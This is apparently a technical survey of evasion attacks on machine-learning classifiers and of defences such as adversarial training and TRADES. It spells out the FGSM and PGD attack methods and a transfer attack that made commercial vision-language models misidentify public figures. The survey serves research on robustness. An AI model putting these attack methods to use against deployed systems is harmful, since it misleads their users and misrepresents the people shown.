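# Adversarial training, feature scattering and detection as defences against evasion attacks, and why many defences were later broken

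## Evasion attacks and how robustness is measured

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong, without altering the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might reword an email until the filter lets it through, or someone might alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing but an image classifier names the wrong object. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them, often soon after publication.

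*Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, dates the earliest work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a simple filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, reposted in 2017), presented a more general method and tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Deleting an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker in these tests could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts.

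Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would alter the network's answer. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected the objects or the background to change visibly. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correctly classified.

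### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier turns these into one raw score per class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula converts the logits z into probabilities, where the probability of class i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j.

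The loss measures how badly the model does on one labelled input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose there are three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If an attacker changes the logits to 3, 3.2 and 1, the probability of the correct class falls to 0.42, the loss rises to 0.86, and the model now predicts the second class.

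During training, an algorithm computes how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change with each input value. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which consists of 3,072 numbers, one per value. The attacker uses the sign of each number to decide whether to brighten or darken the corresponding pixel value to increase the loss.

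### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without stated limits, a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker can replace the whole image.

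The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). As for capabilities, most research on images allows any change up to a fixed size. Given an image x whose correct class is y, an adversarial example x′ satisfies

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the classifier's answer on x′ is not y,

with every pixel value still in its legal range. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ distance, ε caps the change to each single value. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness, about 0.03. Under the ℓ2 distance, ε caps the length of the whole change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5.

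The two budgets permit different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 fits the ℓ2 budget and is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Robustness measured under one distance is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other.

Neither budget describes real attackers well, as Carlini and colleagues admit. Someone trying to evade a malware detector needs the program to keep working and does not care whether the file looks similar. They argue that the budgets are still useful because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems right, but a model that withstands those changes may still misclassify an image that has been rotated or had a sticker added.

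Authors have defined the attacker's knowledge more loosely than any other part of the threat model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and how the defence works, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), found that defence papers used these terms, along with "grey-box" and "no-box", with slightly different meanings. They want any serious threat model to give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the right to send queries. Carlini and colleagues go further and apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which lets a defender keep a small, replaceable secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, but says the defender must assume that the attacker knows the design.

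### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes as small as 0.03 can matter, using only a linear model, one whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases each input by ε if its weight is positive and decreases it by ε if its weight is negative. Each change adds ε times the size of the weight, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

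With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, although no input moves by more than about 0.03. If the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers is smaller than that, the answer flips. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, with equal probability, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller.

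Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of normal images and 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25. That is a large budget, but the original digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered versions.

Deep networks are not linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss L and takes a single step:

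x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the input. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The attack's success does not prove the linear explanation, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear sum shows why high-dimensional inputs are dangerous, but it is an incomplete account of deep networks.

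If the function bends, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its nearest edge.

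On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. A pixel value that began at 120 may therefore range from 112 to 128. If it is now 127 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. Another value began at 60, is now 66 and has a negative gradient. It drops to 64, which is within its range, so the projection leaves it unchanged. A third began at 253 and is now 254. The step would take it to 256, but it stops at 255, the maximum brightness. The attacker updates all 3,072 values at once, then recomputes the gradient at the new image. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

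PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker runs it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. They based their defence on this conjecture, training the model to minimise the highest loss that PGD could find within the budget.

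### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who cannot compute gradients has two main options, one of which is to query the model. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes, but this takes many more queries. Some defences check for long runs of near-identical queries.

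The other route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. Both of the 2013 papers found that this often works. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on just 100 files, labelled by the target detector, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Szegedy and colleagues got more uneven results on handwritten digits. Examples built on a heavily regularised linear model made a small neural network err 48% of the time, compared with 5% for random noise about twice as large. But examples built on that small network fooled a slightly larger one only 6.6% of the time. The linear model's examples needed changes more than twice as large, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

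Transfer matters well beyond small test sets. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked six deployed vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in prose. They ran ordinary PGD on freely available image-encoding networks, then gave the resulting pictures to commercial systems without access to their weights. In one test they altered photographs of ten public figures so that models would mistake each person for one of the other nine. The four models that named people failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and gave the name the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%.

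An attentive viewer could sometimes see traces of the attack's changes, and images with prominent text were harder to attack. Photographs of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, while 8/255 was usually enough for other images. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used no new technique, so their success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against these systems.

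### What a measured accuracy means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but nobody can check every perturbation to measure robust accuracy. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted settings, so the image has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

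So researchers attack the model and count the images on which the attack fails. Each success settles the matter for one image, because an adversarial example is there for anyone to check. A failure settles nothing: the model may be strong on that image, or the attack may be weak. The count of survivors can therefore be too high and never too low, which makes every such result an upper bound on robust accuracy. (Lower bounds exist too, but they take mathematical proof.)

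The gap can be large even for a good defence. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model, which they had trained on attacked images, in several ways at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
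| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on normal images | 86.0% |

The weights are the same in every row, but someone who ran only the last test would conclude that the model was almost immune. 20-step PGD was not the strongest possible test either. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work, which had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. The best single attack lowered robust accuracy to 44.28%. Counting an image as lost if any of the four succeeded lowered it to 44.04%, since the attacks did not all fail on the same images. The correction of three points is modest, which suggests that the original test was good, but 44.04% is still only a tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

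An example from malware detection shows how an ill-suited attack can make a model look robust. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector in 2013 and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack on a non-linear version succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They found this robustness surprising and suggested that the model's complex transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert. But they had in effect designed their attack to fool linear models. The gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues evaded non-linear detectors of the same family, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that their explanation was wrong.

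In tests by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors. Their output was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the gradient attack stopped after a few steps. The attack worked once the researchers added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones. Later writers call this kind of false robustness gradient masking.

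A weak attack is one that often misses adversarial examples within the budget. FGSM on its own is the standard example; Carlini and colleagues note that Goodfellow's group designed it to demonstrate linearity and never meant it as a serious test. A static attack is designed without regard to the defence under test. It may be strong against ordinary models and still fail against a new defence for incidental reasons, such as a step that breaks the gradient calculation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses "adaptive attack" to mean one designed to target a particular defence. The attack's designer studies how the defence works, asks why existing attacks might fail, and changes the loss or the search accordingly. An adaptive attack can still be weak if the designer picks a loss that can rise without bringing the model any closer to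 a wrong answer.

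## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks each training image using the network's current weights, then trains the network on the attacked image. Goodfellow's group tried it with FGSM in 2014, so it is one of the oldest defences for neural networks. The classifiers with the highest measured robustness to small pixel changes still use it.

### The minimax problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that loss with the loss after the worst allowed perturbation:

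min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, which changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is training, which changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. This form comes from robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

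If the cross-entropy loss is below 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability, so an image has no adversarial example within the budget if the formula's inner maximum is below 0.69. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Training instead uses the highest loss that PGD finds, so a low training loss doesn't rule out adversarial examples that PGD missed.

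The outer step is also difficult because the worst perturbation changes with the weights, so training on the current one might not lower the new maximum. For a smooth loss, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction for changing the weights that reduces the inner maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

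### One training batch

On CIFAR-10, each round of their training starts with a batch of images, say 128, which the program crops and flips at random, as in ordinary training. It then shifts every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8 brightness levels and takes seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, keeping the weights fixed. The seven steps together can move a value by 14 levels, almost the full width of the permitted range. Finally, the program computes the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, updates the weights once and discards the attacked images.

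Training then computes the attack on the next batch from the updated weights. When an image appears again, PGD starts from a new random point, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD several times per batch. Each update takes eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, whereas ordinary training takes one.

Attacking the finished network once, storing the attacked images and retraining on them, as a 2020 comparison of defences for medical images did, would take much less computation. However, retraining changes the network's weights, and the stored images were made using the old ones. The network learns to classify those particular images, but an attacker can then search for new ones using the new weights. Examples made using a different network can also be very weak. In the Mądry tests, PGD images built on a normally trained copy barely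 affected the defended network.

The network also has to be large enough. A straight line may be enough to separate two classes of points, but separating the boxes of allowed perturbations around those points can take a much more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. For CIFAR-10, they made each layer of a standard network ten times wider. This wider network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

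Handwritten digits were easier to defend. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, FGSM reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random starts.

### How one-step training fails

Training against a single FGSM step takes much less computation than training against seven PGD steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used the single-step method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack was meant to cause errors, but it raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on unaltered images to 88.7% on images changed by up to 8 brightness steps.

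They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute which pixels to brighten and which to darken, so the pattern it adds depends on the label. Suppose the attack tends to add one faint texture to cats and another to dogs. A network trained on thousands of such images can learn to classify them by the texture instead of the animal. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. They also rechecked the digit classifier from Goodfellow's 2014 work and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

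They fixed the leak by pushing each image towards the class that the network considered least likely, which does not require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. But when they attacked a network trained this way with many small steps instead of one, accuracy fell to 3.0%, against 1.8% for a network with no defence. The adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it protected the network only against one-step attacks.

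*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of the diagnosis, reporting label leaking even when the attack never used the true labels. It argues that any network trained on one-step examples can show the effect. Under either explanation, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a sign that something is wrong with the attack.

The second failure is what *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls catastrophic overfitting. The paper revived one-step training by starting from a random point within the budget before taking the FGSM step, a method usually called fast adversarial training. It can work, but with a bad choice of step size, learning rate or training length, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images.

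A made-up example shows how a model trained against FGSM can remain vulnerable to PGD. At first, the loss on one image rises from 0.2 with no perturbation to 1.5 at the full budget in the FGSM direction. Training measures the loss only at the full budget, so it can reduce the loss there to 0.1 while the loss halfway rises to 3. FGSM then fails because it takes the full step, while PGD takes smaller steps, stops halfway and succeeds.

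*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average. FGSM approximates the loss as linear, and this approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. If this explanation is right, the benefit should vanish as the perturbation budget grows, and it largely does. With ε = 16/255, fast training reached 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps.

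*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that one-step training succeeds when it can recover from a collapse. In its experiment, training used no random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to overfit. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, while ordinary fast training failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. So the random start is not essential, but the straight-line explanation of why it helps could still be correct.

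The random start also only delays the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to about the 70th in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). The usual precaution is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it falls. The problem is still being studied. *SORA* (2026), a proposal for faster training, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome the collapse.

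### TRADES

Mądry's method never trains on the clean image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss that handles the clean image and the attack separately. They began by splitting the errors a classifier makes under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural errors are images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

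min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image and f(x′) is its output on an attacked version within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, whether or not either is correct. The number β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, weights the second term. They proved that a loss of this form bounds the robust error for two classes, and the version for many classes is an extension by analogy.

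In practice the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the earlier example, an attack changed the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 3.2 and 1. The loss on the clean image was 0.17, and the divergence between the two outputs is 0.39. With β = 6 the total is 0.17 + 6 × 0.39, or about 2.5, nearly all of it from the divergence term. Mądry's loss for the same image would be 0.86, the cross-entropy of the attacked image alone.

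The inner attack is PGD with this divergence in place of the usual loss. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

Raising β moves the network along a scale from accurate to robust. These are the results for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with ε = 0.031, almost the same as 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
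|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The last step lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robustness by only one. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered accuracy under attack only to 56.43%, which suggests that the 20-step attack had not simply stopped too early. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

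Networks trained with TRADES can still appear much more robust under PGD than they are. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed between runs. One network scored 24.4% under 10-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have selected the less robust network, which also had higher clean accuracy.

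The difference came mostly from the one attack in the set that uses no gradients, which points to gradient masking. Li and colleagues think that a loss comparing outputs with other outputs, rather than with labels, lets the network overfit to the perturbations of its own training attack. With β = 3, the problem affected 7 of 10 runs with batches of 256 images and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, it was rare at any batch size they tried. This is a reason to test every trained network separately, even when the method has a good record.

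### Free training and early stopping

Free adversarial training is another way to reduce computation. The backward pass that computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can also produce the gradient with respect to the pixels, with almost no extra work. Ordinary PGD training uses only one of these gradients at each step. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes free training as using both, so that one backward pass updates the weights and the perturbation together. The program repeats this several times on the same batch so that the perturbation can grow, then uses that perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

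Training makes fewer passes through the data when it repeats each batch more often, which keeps the total work constant. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, two repeats gave 91.5% clean accuracy and 33% to 35% accuracy under various attacks. Eight repeats gave 86.0% and 46% to 47%, and training took about 13 hours in both cases. Ten repeats lowered clean accuracy by another two points and did not improve robustness further. Many consecutive updates on the same images harm a network even without an attack, which limits how many repeats the method can use.

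Training for too long reduces robustness on new images, even with a strong inner attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical run in which a network was trained against 10-step PGD. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was reduced at the 100th pass through the data. Robust accuracy on test images jumped, then fell substantially as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network stays robust on its training images.

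Early stopping is the simple fix. The trainer sets aside some images, attacks them after each pass through the training data and keeps the weights that did best. One widely copied recipe sets aside 1,024 of the training images and attacks them with 40 PGD steps. Which weights are kept depends on the attack used, so Li and colleagues could have ended up with the wrong TRADES network this way.

### Extra and generated data

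The second term of the TRADES loss does not contain the label, so it can use unlabelled images. Robust self-training builds on this by first training an ordinary network on the labelled images and using it to assign labels, some of which are wrong, to a large extra set. A new network then trains on both sets with a robust loss. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the combined loss for TRADES, with separate weights for the original and the extra images.

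More recent work generates the extra images with a diffusion model, which learns to produce pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model can turn the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into many millions of similar ones. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Raising that share from zero to 90% increased clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and accuracy under 40-step PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%. The network was a vision transformer, a type that overfits easily on small datasets, so other networks probably gain less.

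The generated images draw all their information from the original 50,000 and the design of the diffusion model. They seem to help because the network can no longer memorise individual training images.

### How the methods held up in 2020

Croce and Hein retested the published CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack. For the main forms of adversarial training they found the following:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Drop |
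|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| TRADES (ε = 0.031) | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.35 |
| Free training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.72 |
| Fast training | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.85 |
| Early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| Extra data (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |

Every claim was three to five points too high. Other defences in the same study lost more than 30 points, and one fell from 31.4% to zero. This contrast is why people say adversarial training survived. The ranking of the methods changed very little, with extra data still first, followed by early stopping and TRADES within half a point of each other.

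Adversarial training has an advantage in such tests because it changes only the network's weights. It adds no filter, random step or detector that might stop an attack from computing gradients. Gradient masking can still appear, as it did in the TRADES runs on CIFAR-100. Claims for CIFAR-100 were also generally less reliable. The early-stopped network's robust accuracy on that dataset fell from a claimed 28.1% to 18.95%.

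### Scale and the current record

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed its 186 models in July 2026. The leaders were:

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
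| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The leaderboard alone does not show whether progress has slowed or people have stopped submitting models.

Most of the rise from 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10 seems to have come from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much each contributes. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this kind:

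loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better generated images lower both B and E.

According to the fit, earlier record holders had trained networks that were too big on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights on the same computing budget as the previous leader, which had 267 million. Their network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. They reached 73.71% with a bigger budget, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million different generated images.

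Wu and colleagues later reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy with a vision transformer trained for 10,000 passes through the data. If each pass covers 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the model trained on 500 million attacked images, which would take about 43 hours at their reported speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. A smaller network of the same type, trained for a fifth as long, reached 71.31% robust accuracy. The larger network and longer training therefore added less than four points, a modest gain for so much extra computation on 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes.

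The scaling formula predicts that returns will keep shrinking. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extends a fitted curve to a billion times more computing, so the exact number is unreliable. A better training method would also change the curve. But the conclusion that present methods cannot close the gap by scale alone does not depend on the exact number.

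The ceiling arises because people also misclassify many of the attacked images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their average score would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. Some had become ambiguous, and others now looked convincingly like something else, including one labelled as a horse that people no longer took for a horse.

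The panel had only three viewers, and they were not very independent because they came from the same team. The finding still suggests that a budget of 8/255 is not always harmless on such small images, especially when the attacked network is robust and the attack has to change what the image shows. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger networks tend to be more robust on ImageNet, but that larger language models are not reliably more robust than small ones.

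### What it costs

The first drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. Defence papers usually report the defended network's accuracy on these images but not a normal network's, and Bunzel set out to supply the missing comparison. For the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 whose exact architecture had a published normal score, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average. The drop was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These are estimates, because the normal scores come from other papers with different training recipes.

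The best robust networks classify clean images more accurately than the average robust network, but they still make many more errors than the best normal classifiers. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of clean images right, while the best normal classifier gets 99.5%, so the robust network makes about thirteen times as many errors.

The second drawback is the amount of computation required. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal step, before counting the larger network and the extra data. Free and fast training avoid most of this increase, but their networks scored 41% to 43% under AutoAttack, well below the best of their time. Once trained, the network classifies an image as quickly as any other of its size.

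The third drawback is that adversarial training protects poorly against perturbations other than those used in training. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at one value of ε became robust only at that value, and they recommended choosing ε at random for each image. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and its robustness dropped sharply just above that value. The network kept good accuracy under fairly large ℓ2 perturbations, which it had never trained on, but they tested this only with PGD, so the measured accuracy could be too high.

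Attacks can also move or recolour the whole image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which the best models at the time failed on shifted and rotated images. It also cites work in which changing hue and saturation, while leaving brightness unchanged, cut the accuracy of standard image networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training at that budget gives no reason to expect protection against rotation.

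### Why clean accuracy falls

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. One view is that it comes from the task itself. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into segments of length ε whose labels alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because every point is within ε of a segment with the other label and an attacker can always change the answer. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attack. In this example, collecting more data cannot remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

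The example is sound, but photographs may not resemble it closely. It requires images of different classes to lie within reach of each other. The invalid images suggest that this happens on CIFAR-10, but only for about 7% of test images, and people easily recognise most of the others after an attack. A conflict in the task could explain part of the loss at this budget, and would matter more at larger ones.

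Another explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that networks have been too small. A robust boundary is more complicated, and a network that cannot represent it loses clean accuracy first. The tiny networks of Mądry and colleagues, for example, ended up predicting the same class for every input. Kurakin and colleagues found weak evidence of this effect on ImageNet, where a deeper network lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy and a shallower one lost 0.8.

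The shortage of data has the strongest evidence behind it. Extra data raises accuracy on both clean and attacked images, whereas if the two were simply in competition, raising one should lower the other. Carmon's network beat TRADES by almost five points on clean images and by more than six under AutoAttack, and in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, generated images added 17 points to both kinds of accuracy. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had suggested a related idea, that adversarial training restrains the network, which helps when the network would otherwise memorise a small training set and hurts when it already has difficulty fitting a large one.

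In the original TRADES experiments, each increase in the weight β improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues varied β again with 50 million generated images, and raising it from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%. With enough data, then, part of the apparent trade-off came from a poorly chosen β.

Even after training on 500 million images, adversarially trained networks have clean accuracy about four points below that of the best normal classifiers, so a lack of data does not explain the whole gap. Some of it may come from the attacks used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that these attacks also produce invalid images, which would mean the network is trained to label a picture a horse when it no longer looks like one. If so, a better definition of the allowed changes could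 recover some clean accuracy that more data or a larger network would not.

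## Masked gradients and the attacks that get around them

Gradient masking is a large part of why several defences lost far more accuracy in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests than adversarially trained networks did. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail because there are no adversarial examples within the budget, or because there are many but the gradient does not lead to them. The measured accuracy looks equally good in both cases.

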